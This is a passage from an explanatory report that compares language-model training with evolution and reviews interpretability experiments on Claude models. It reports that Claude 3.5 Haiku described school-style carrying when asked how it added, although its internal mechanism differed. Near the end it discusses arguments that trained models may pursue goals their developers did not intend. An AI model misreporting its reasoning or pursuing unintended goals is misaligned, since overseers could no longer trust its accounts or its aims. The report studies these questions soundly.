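Mutations are random, whereas the training program calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), two linguists who defend the evolutionary comparison in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, blur this important difference when they call each step of gradient descent "a small mutation". Their own definition of evolution is blind variation and environmental selection in populations over generations, and gradient descent does not vary the weights blindly.

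The calculation makes gradient descent fast, but each slope describes only the effect of a tiny change to the current weights, not whether there are better solutions further away. If the slopes are all practically zero, the weights hardly move, while a large mutation might still reach something useful by luck. Mutations can also duplicate an entire gene, which lets one copy take on a new function while the other keeps the old one. Gradient descent normally adjusts a fixed set of weights and cannot add new ones.

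This difference affects how each process gets past setbacks. In one population of digital organisms, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half. The damaged organism only had to reproduce once, and the rest of the population was unaffected. Training has only one current copy of the weights. An update based on a sample of text may slightly raise the loss on the whole collection, but small steps are very unlikely to carry a model through a setback as large as the organism's. A model might not need to go through one, though, because a weight can change gradually, while an instruction in a digital organism is either present or absent. A network with billions of weights also offers many ways around a setback. So we can't infer that gradient descent reaches fewer complex mechanisms than selection does.

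Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, map evolution onto training differently. They compare the random starting weights to a large initial pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns and suppresses the rest. Evolution keeps producing new variation on top of what selection has already built, but training does not replenish the pool. They argue that this is why networks lose old abilities when they learn new tasks, since a new training signal changes the whole network and nothing protects the earlier patterns. The problem is less severe in pretraining, because developers can mix all kinds of text from the start.

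Sexual reproduction also reshuffles genes in every generation. Each gene variant is combined with many different sets of other genes, so one that works well with only a few of them tends to become rarer. A weight stays with the same other weights throughout training, so training can fit it to their particular values. This is a reason to expect the parts of a model to be harder to separate than the parts of an animal, although it is not evidence that they are. Developers do compare training runs and build on the successful ones, and this is the evolution that Kaznatcheev and Kording write about. But that process selects among model designs, and the mechanisms inside each model come from its own training.

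Organisms change the conditions under which selection acts on them. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned some organisms and made new ways of life possible for others. Hosts evolve defences against parasites and parasites evolve ways around them, so a trait that works well in one generation may fail in a later one. Vanchurin and colleagues count this kind of arms race among the major sources of biological complexity. Pretraining has no equivalent feedback. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so a language model's environment is essentially static, as van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro point out.

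A static environment makes the complexity of language models easier to explain, since it has to come from the text, the architecture and the update rule rather than from competition with other models. The loss on a fixed collection of text is also a consistent measure of progress, unlike average fitness, which is measured relative to others whose fitness may change too. Reinforcement learning is more like evolution in a changing environment, because each update uses the model's own responses. The text that one generation of models produces may also end up in the training data of the next.

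### How much information each step brings

Natural selection acts on one result from an organism's entire life, its number of surviving offspring, which reflects the combined effects of all its genes. Researchers have tried to calculate how much information a population can gain this way. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) concludes that the genetic information expressed in part of an organism can grow only at a rate set by the selection on that part, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. He repeats this result in a 2022 postscript. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, puts the limit for an entire mammalian gene pool at 1 bit per generation and claims that sexual reproduction does not raise it.

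The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain on the order of √G bits.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a genome has 100 million sites and that a random half of them are good in each individual. The number of good sites then has a standard deviation of 5,000. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if only that half reproduces, the average rises by about 4,000 good sites in one generation. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and produces new variety for the next round of selection. Without recombination, each lineage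 depends on its own helpful mutations.

MacKay's model assumes that every site makes a small, independent contribution, which is unusually favourable to selection. Watkins, in the slides *Precision of adaptation*, similarly concludes that sexual evolution can take in much more information than asexual evolution, but only if the genome spreads its information over many sites. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general upper limit on how fast selection can gain information, and find that it gains the most for a given amount of variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each site. No single speed limit therefore applies to every genome. These works also don't all measure the same thing, since MacKay counts good sites while Hledík and colleagues measure how strongly selection shapes the whole population.

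In language-model training, every token provides a separate correction. If the average loss is 2, a batch of a million tokens contains about 2.9 million bits that the model failed to predict. Much of this is unpredictable noise, and the model retains only some of the rest, so the figure is a generous upper limit on what it could learn from the batch. The program also calculates all billion slopes from the same text, so they are not a billion independent pieces of information. Even so, the model can learn details that matter in very few contexts, such as the birthplace of a minor politician. Selection would be unlikely to preserve a gene variant with such a small benefit, because chance would affect its spread more than the benefit would.

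### The genomic bottleneck

The two processes also differ in how much they can store. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew attention to the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), and we can see how narrow it is by counting bits. Each letter of DNA takes 2 bits, while naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37. In round numbers, the sizes are:

| What is described | How large it is | Bits |
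|---|---|---|
| Roundworm genome | 100 million letters | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Roundworm wiring | 302 neurons, with a yes or no for each ordered pair | 9 × 10⁴ |
| Human genome | 3 billion letters | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Human brain wiring | 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights at 16 bits each | 2.8 × 10¹² |

A roundworm's genome has more than enough room to list every connection between its neurons. The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to do the same for a human brain, even if it described nothing else and left out the strengths of the connections. It therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain, each used many times. Experience then fills in much of the detail, which is lost when the person dies unless other people have learned it.

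These rules can turn a small genetic change into a large and orderly change in the body. Erden and Faltings describe an experiment in which a change to the pathways that control eye development caused fruit flies to grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. This was possible because the flies' genome already contained a procedure for building an eye. Nothing in gradient descent requires a language model's weights to be organised this way.

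Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that the finished model will use, and the model file contains all of them, so anyone with the file can copy them exactly. Like DNA, the weights can pass unchanged from one copy to another, which is one reason Olah compares the two. But each weight also sets the strength of a particular connection, as a synapse does in a brain. A model can therefore keep a one-off fact or a special rule that would never fit in a genome, and we can't assume that its mechanisms will be as compact as the genome's procedure for building an eye.

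Models face a different bottleneck, because they have too few weights to memorise all their training text. For example, developers have trained models with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. This favours weights that compress the text, whereas the genomic bottleneck favours networks that can be described briefly. A model could compress its training text well and still have wiring with no short description.

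In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev and colleagues tested an artificial genomic bottleneck. They gave each neuron in a network a short binary label and trained a much smaller network, which served as the genome, to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. Even when the genome was several orders of magnitude smaller than the network it described, the reconstructed network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one before any training of its own. On more complex problems, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks. The bottleneck, which standard language-model training lacks, thus seems to favour simpler and more reusable wiring.

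### Learning, breeding or evolution?

The genomic bottleneck gives critics of the evolutionary comparison one of their best arguments. If a genome contains instructions for building a learner, then its closest counterpart is the code that sets up training, and the weights correspond to what the learner picks up during its life. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Process | What changes | How the changes arise | What decides which changes last |
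|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common gene variants are in a population | Random mutation and recombination | Survival and reproduction |
| Selective breeding | How common gene variants are in a population | Random mutation and recombination | A breeder's choice of parents |
| Learning within a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Rules that respond to experience | Prediction errors and rewards, some of them innate |
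| Next-token training | Weights in one model | Calculated slopes | The loss on text that developers chose |

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities), Steven Byrnes argues that gradient descent is better compared to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. He compares the human genome to the code for training and running a model, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model. Evolution has no role in this comparison because engineers write the code.

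The essay argues against a narrower claim than the comparison in this report. Byrnes argues that people, rather than an automated search, will design the learning algorithm for AGI. He thinks automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, which have to deal with the shapes and colours of every kind of truck. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and work by fairly simple principles. So Byrnes can reject evolution as a model for the development of AGI and still accept that a simple training procedure produces very complicated networks. He cites GPT-3 as an example of how much a simple learning algorithm with a "ridiculously simple objective" can do.

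Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches a similar view by counting updates. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in AI abilities, like the one humans made once they had culture. Assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, Pope calculates that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one change to the gene pool. When most animals die, almost everything they learned is lost. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned, and Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

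Language-model training doesn't have these two levels. The program updates the same weights from start to finish, so learning accumulates in them. It doesn't create billions of learners, discard what they learned and keep a slight change to their starting instructions. In this respect, training is more like one long life than a sequence of generations.

Lifetime learning is also an imperfect match. Buckman's objection, that people have no separate training phase and need far less text, applies here too. Byrnes himself stresses that a person working on a hard problem keeps learning and builds on each new idea, while GPT-3's weights stayed fixed after training. More recent models can write out long chains of reasoning and use their earlier conclusions, which partly makes up for this difference, but doing so does not normally change their weights. Children also start with brains that evolution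 has organised, whereas a language model's weights start out random. Neuroscientists have not established that the brain calculates anything like the slopes that gradient descent uses.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use some of these differences to defend evolution as the better comparison. They want to show that language models' success does not refute the theory that children are born with a universal grammar, a capacity that guides how they acquire language. They distinguish maturation, in which an innate ability unfolds, from learning and from evolution. If training is more like evolution than learning, a model's acquiring grammar from text is little evidence about whether a child could do so by learning alone. They also describe the transformer architecture as a "digital genome" that limits what training can find.

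Their point about children is reasonable, but it does not depend on calling training evolution. They need only observe that a model sees far more text than a child hears and that its architecture favours some solutions over others. Their argument from timescales is weaker. They report that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a figure they got from ChatGPT, and say that this comes close to an evolutionary timescale. But 2,855 years is little more than 100 human generations, and they put the evolution of human language at tens to hundreds of thousands of years.

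A model goes through far fewer "generations" in training than there have been in the history of life, although the opposite has been claimed. If each update counts as a generation, training on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3 million takes only 100,000 generations, while microbes that reproduced once a day for 3.5 billion years would have had over a trillion.

Their paper contains a useful prediction. If models have evolved something like a universal grammar, they should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little text but have trouble with an invented language that breaks the rules of human grammar. A positive result would suggest that models and people have similar constraints on language. It would not show how the models acquired them, because a learning process could produce the same constraints.

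Selective breeding is another alternative. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and the people who turned wolves into dogs favoured behaviour that suited life with humans. Developers likewise choose the training text and which responses earn rewards. The comparison captures this control over the objective, which is missing from natural selection and only partly present in human learning, since nobody can freely change what a brain finds rewarding. But breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear, and they can only select whole animals. The comparison fits reinforcement learning best, because that training favours some of a model's responses over others. It fits pretraining less well, because developers don't select among a group of models to produce the next generation.

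Lifetime learning is therefore the closer comparison for explaining how the weights change. Evolution is still a useful example of a short rule that builds complicated and initially mysterious mechanisms without a designer, and that example doesn't require training to involve mutation, death or a population. The comparison is misleading when someone infers a property of models from a feature of evolution that training lacks, such as a compact genome or recombination.

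Some writers use the same analogy to predict that AI models will acquire goals their developers did not intend. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people use contraception and care about many things besides reproduction, so a model trained on one objective might also end up pursuing something else. Pope's main objection is that evolution shaped a learning process rather than training human values directly. People who grow up in the modern world learn from different experiences than their ancestors did, so they are more like the product of a new training run than like a finished model in an unfamiliar setting. Defenders of the prediction reply that it never depended on the details of evolution. They use human evolution only to illustrate that good performance in training does not settle how a system achieves that performance or what it will do in new situations.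 This reply is sound, but it shows only that unintended goals are possible, not that they are likely. Complex mechanisms are not enough to establish the prediction either, since a model could have an intricate mechanism for matching brackets without pursuing any goal. The prediction also requires evidence that a model represents some outcome, chooses its outputs because they lead to that outcome, and continues to do so when the outcome conflicts with what its developers wanted.

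## What mechanisms have been found inside language models?

The analogy with evolution makes it plausible that a simple training objective could produce complex mechanisms, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it has. Lindsey and colleagues ran such experiments on several abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs to choose which parts of the model to change.

### How an attribution graph is made

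In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that uses features instead of neurons, because single neurons are hard to interpret. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of every MLP layer while keeping nearly all its features inactive on any given input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

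The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. It reconstructs the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. The researchers also trained transcoders for a smaller model with 18 layers. Without correction, the best of these chose the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

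To study a single prompt, they correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They measure the difference between the real and the reconstructed output at each layer and token, and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. With attention fixed, they can calculate the influence of one feature on another by multiplication:

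influence = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of these influences. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. A "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 2.9, about 70 per cent of which comes from "Dallas". The error node's 0.3 remains unexplained, because nobody can interpret an error node or trace where its value came from.

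Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. It may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles. The simple diagrams in their publications show these groups.

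A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypotheses by changing the activity of groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. On the prompt about the state containing Dallas, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The model therefore used a representation of the state to find its capital, although the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

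Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part of the computation, which is why an attention head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs practically useless on many prompts. On others, the error nodes hid the mechanism. When they gave the model a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so they couldn't trace what had led it to refuse.

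### Adding 36 and 59

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

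The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a feature could recognise directly that two numbers add up to 5. If the first number a contributes p(a) and the second number b contributes q(b), both of these totals would have to be above the threshold:

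for 1 + 4: p(1) + q(4)

for 2 + 3: p(2) + q(3)

The same four amounts also make up the totals for two wrong sums:

for 1 + 3: p(1) + q(3)

for 2 + 4: p(2) + q(4)

The two pairs of totals add up to the same amount, so if both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The neurons in the original model have the same limitation. Some of this mechanism's complexity therefore comes from the architecture, since a different kind of unit could detect the sum in one step.

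The researchers tested the paths by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values:

| Features suppressed | Model's answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |

In both tests the tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths supply them. The new last digits are harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning the other test should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against giving the exact numbers much weight. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size disrupted the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

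The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes. When an observation starts at minute 6, the feature helps the model predict that it will end at minute 45. Another is a list of academic references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

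This test is more persuasive than the tests on the original sum because it used a feature identified in one context to predict an error in a very different one. It also suggests why training would favour such a feature. The feature lowers the loss in many kinds of text, as the representation of nationality did in the earlier example of lifts and elevators. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that a reference or a table calls for addition.

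When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had used a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Researchers disagree about whether to call the mechanism it uses to add an algorithm or a set of heuristics.

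The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. Before doing so, they had sometimes judged features by the texts that activated them most strongly, and had wrongly concluded that a feature for the pair 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. There is no complete list of test cases for a feature related to harmful requests or medical symptoms, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

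### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

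Suppressing these features at the line break greatly changed the probability that the line would end in "rabbit", but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. The features also influenced the earlier words in the line. When the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose wording that led towards "habit".

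In another experiment, the researchers injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the injection evidently overrode the rhyme scheme. This experiment shows that the model can build a line around a word represented in advance. The suppression experiment is better evidence that it did so when nobody had intervened.

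The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan a rhyme, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words the model plans. The 70 per cent figure can't show which explanation is right, because it measures what happens after an injection, not how often the model plans a word without one.

### Knowing when a line is full

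Many documents in a model's training text, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to compare the length of the next word with the space remaining. It has no image of the page, and the tokens it receives are numbers that don't directly give the length of a word.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width. In one example, lines can be at most 50 characters long, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the model starts a new line. In a matching example where the element is tin, the line reaches only 46 characters, so the word fits.

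The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. In the early layers, they found ten features that represent the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a different range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which are neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

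The ten features are pieces of a single curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting line. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. The word "manifold" in the paper's title refers to a curved line or surface of this kind.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions of the residual stream keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing very large values. A straight line would need such values at one end to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions.

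The curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. In a simplified version, each count is a point on a circle, and every additional character moves the point round by 2 degrees. The width of the previous line is a point on the same circle. An attention head multiplies the two vectors together, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The result is greatest when the count equals the width. If the head first rotates the count forward by the equivalent of five characters, the formula becomes:

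match = cos(2° × (count + 5 − width))

With a width of 50, the results are:

| Characters so far | Match without rotation | Match after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After the rotation, the match is greatest when five characters remain, and the same rotation works for any width. If the model stored each count as a single number, multiplying the count by the width would give a result that grew along the line without marking where the line ends.

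Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform a rotation like this on the real, more complicated curve. They measured alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the residual stream, the representations of count and width had a similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transformed them, their similarity came close to 1 for widths slightly greater than the count. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

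As the table suggests, one rotation gives only a rough estimate. One of the heads produced similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different rotations, and the sum distinguishes all the distances near the end of the line. In later layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Given one place where a line should end and another where it shouldn't, this boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

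To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed its six dimensions from an early layer. This raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. They also replaced the representation of 42 characters in the aluminium example with the average representation of other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. Both results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the curve to decide when to break lines than a general drop in performance would be.

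The neat geometry may still be an idealisation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a three-dimensional helix fitted to another model's character counts had little effect on shorter lines but caused more errors as the lines got longer. The model may have represented the count partly outside the helix, or had another way to predict breaks in shorter lines.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to analyse the task without attribution graphs, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The graph helped them find the right ones, but it described the mechanism as a large number of features exciting and inhibiting one another. They call this a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The mechanism can be described more briefly as the rotation of a curve, so part of the apparent complexity came from using features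 as units. The model still constructs the curve in a complicated way. In the first layer, several attention heads each contribute a roughly straight piece, and heads in the next layer use the combined result to make the count more accurate.

### Representations of words the model could say

Each of these mechanisms handles one kind of task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and another group of colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that many tasks share. Most of the experiments used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

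They calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to a single context. This gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

Applying J and then the model's unembedding to any activity gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also gives one direction in the residual stream for each token, and they call the patterns that a small number of these directions can form the "J-space". About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

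On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, swaps of this kind made the new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

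The J-lens selects directions for their effect on output, so changing them would be expected to affect what the model says. To test whether the "spider" direction might simply contain some of the representation of 8, the researchers swapped the directions for the answers instead. Swaps of intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than the answer swaps, which suggests that they changed the intermediate step before the model had worked out the answer.

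The main causal test compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. For each intermediate concept, the researchers built a representation without using the J-lens, by averaging the activity on several prompts that implied the concept. They then split this representation into the part inside the J-space, with 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the much larger remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

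| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original level | 6% |

The remainder lost most of its effect when the researchers prevented it from altering the J-space. So the model relied mainly on a small part of its representation for these questions, and a pattern's size was a poor indicator of its importance.

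If the J-space is shared, a single swap should work for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The J-lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss the representations the model uses in some of the failed cases.

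The experiments also cover two tasks from the earlier studies. In one, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position in the text changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This supports the earlier finding with a newer model and a tool that doesn't use a learned dictionary of features.

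When the model was continuing a passage with a fixed line width, by contrast, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model thus seems to use the count for routine line breaking without representing it in a form it can report or apply to other questions.

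The word "workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison, but the experiments on intermediate steps don't depend on the comparison. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model, which demonstrates the tool but doesn't repeat the main causal test.

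### Did training build what the tools show?

Interpretability tools could produce artefacts, as electron microscopy has. In the 1950s biologists began to describe pouches in the membranes of bacteria, which they named mesosomes, but these later turned out to be damage from preparing the cells for the microscope. One way to check interpretability tools for similar artefacts is to apply them to an untrained model.

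Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers and copies saved before training began. To score the features, they had a language model write a description of each one and then use the description to judge which words in a text activated it.

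In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. But the scores fell almost to chance when each word was given a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network normally receives the same vector each time a word appears, and enough of this regularity seems to survive through the layers for a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for "lion" or for a comma, even though the network can't use either.

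In trained models, features became more abstract in later layers, responding to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A high average interpretability score doesn't show that training created the features, because the input text and the architecture can produce a similar score without training. For the same reason, the number of readable features in a model isn't evidence of how complex its mechanisms are.

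The experiment does not undermine the mechanisms for addition, rhyme and line breaks in the same way. A model with random weights can't add 36 and 59, so it has no working mechanism for addition and no correct answer of 95 that changing its features could turn into 98. Training must have made the difference between the two models, but it need not have built every part from nothing, because it can use computations that a random network already performs. Heap and colleagues mention work by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned some algorithmic tasks when training changed only the embeddings and left the other weights random.

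The features that researchers find in a trained model depend partly on the tool they use. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

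Even with nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Shared features tended to be easier to interpret, but some unshared ones had clear and accurate descriptions. The dictionaries overlapped more with longer training and with an older type of sparse autoencoder, and less when they had more features. So the figures of 30 and 42 per cent apply to particular designs, not to language models in general.

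The models did not change between these runs, so the dictionaries can't all be the true list of their parts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete inventory of the features it uses. The same applies to attribution graphs, since a different transcoder might divide the addition mechanism into different features. Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem when they collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all 12, and they had to group features by hand to represent something as simple as saying that word.

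A mechanism can still remain the same when the features that describe it change. Line breaking is the best evidence of this. Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, and they could also recover the curve by averaging the model's activity or by training simple classifiers to predict the count. Their tests on the six-dimensional space didn't require the ten features to be the correct units. The evidence for addition and rhyme depends more on the transcoder, although the J-lens provides a partial check on rhyme.

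The main reply to both sets of doubts comes from experiments that change the original model. If the researchers had completely mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9, swapping it for the feature for 9 and 9 would be unlikely to turn 1995 into 1998. Such results support both a feature's label and its role in the mechanism, which a description of the texts that activate the feature cannot do.

These experiments are less precise than the graphs, however. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often by more than the features normally vary, and reported results for the layers where the change had the greatest effect. They also held attention patterns fixed in many tests. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original more systematically, the two responded similarly one layer after a change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences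 grew considerably over later layers. An experiment can therefore confirm that a group of features has the predicted effect while the exact route to that effect remains uncertain.

The published examples are also selected successes, from the quarter or so of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight. We therefore can't estimate how common such mechanisms are, though selection wouldn't produce the change from 95 to 98. The prompts on which the method failed may involve more complicated mechanisms, or just ones that depend on attention. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same models because Anthropic doesn't publish their weights.

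None of these controls separates the effects of next-token prediction from those of the later training that Claude models receive. Line breaking is the clearest case for crediting next-token prediction. Text with fixed line widths is common in pretraining data, and correctly predicting a line break directly lowers the loss. Gurnee and colleagues report that even tiny models can do the task, and they cite work by Michaud and colleagues in which it appeared among the 400 most prominent skills of a Pythia model with 70 million weights. The Pythia models were trained only on next-token prediction, so this one learned to predict line breaks without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, though nobody has shown that it rotates a curve to compare the count with the width.

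## Is a model trained on next-token prediction only a next-token predictor?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates a curve to work out whether the next word fits on the line, it is still predicting the next token, because a line break is a token. People who call language models "just next-token predictors" usually mean that nothing more interesting happens inside them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that they are confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

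### Evolution, learning and thought

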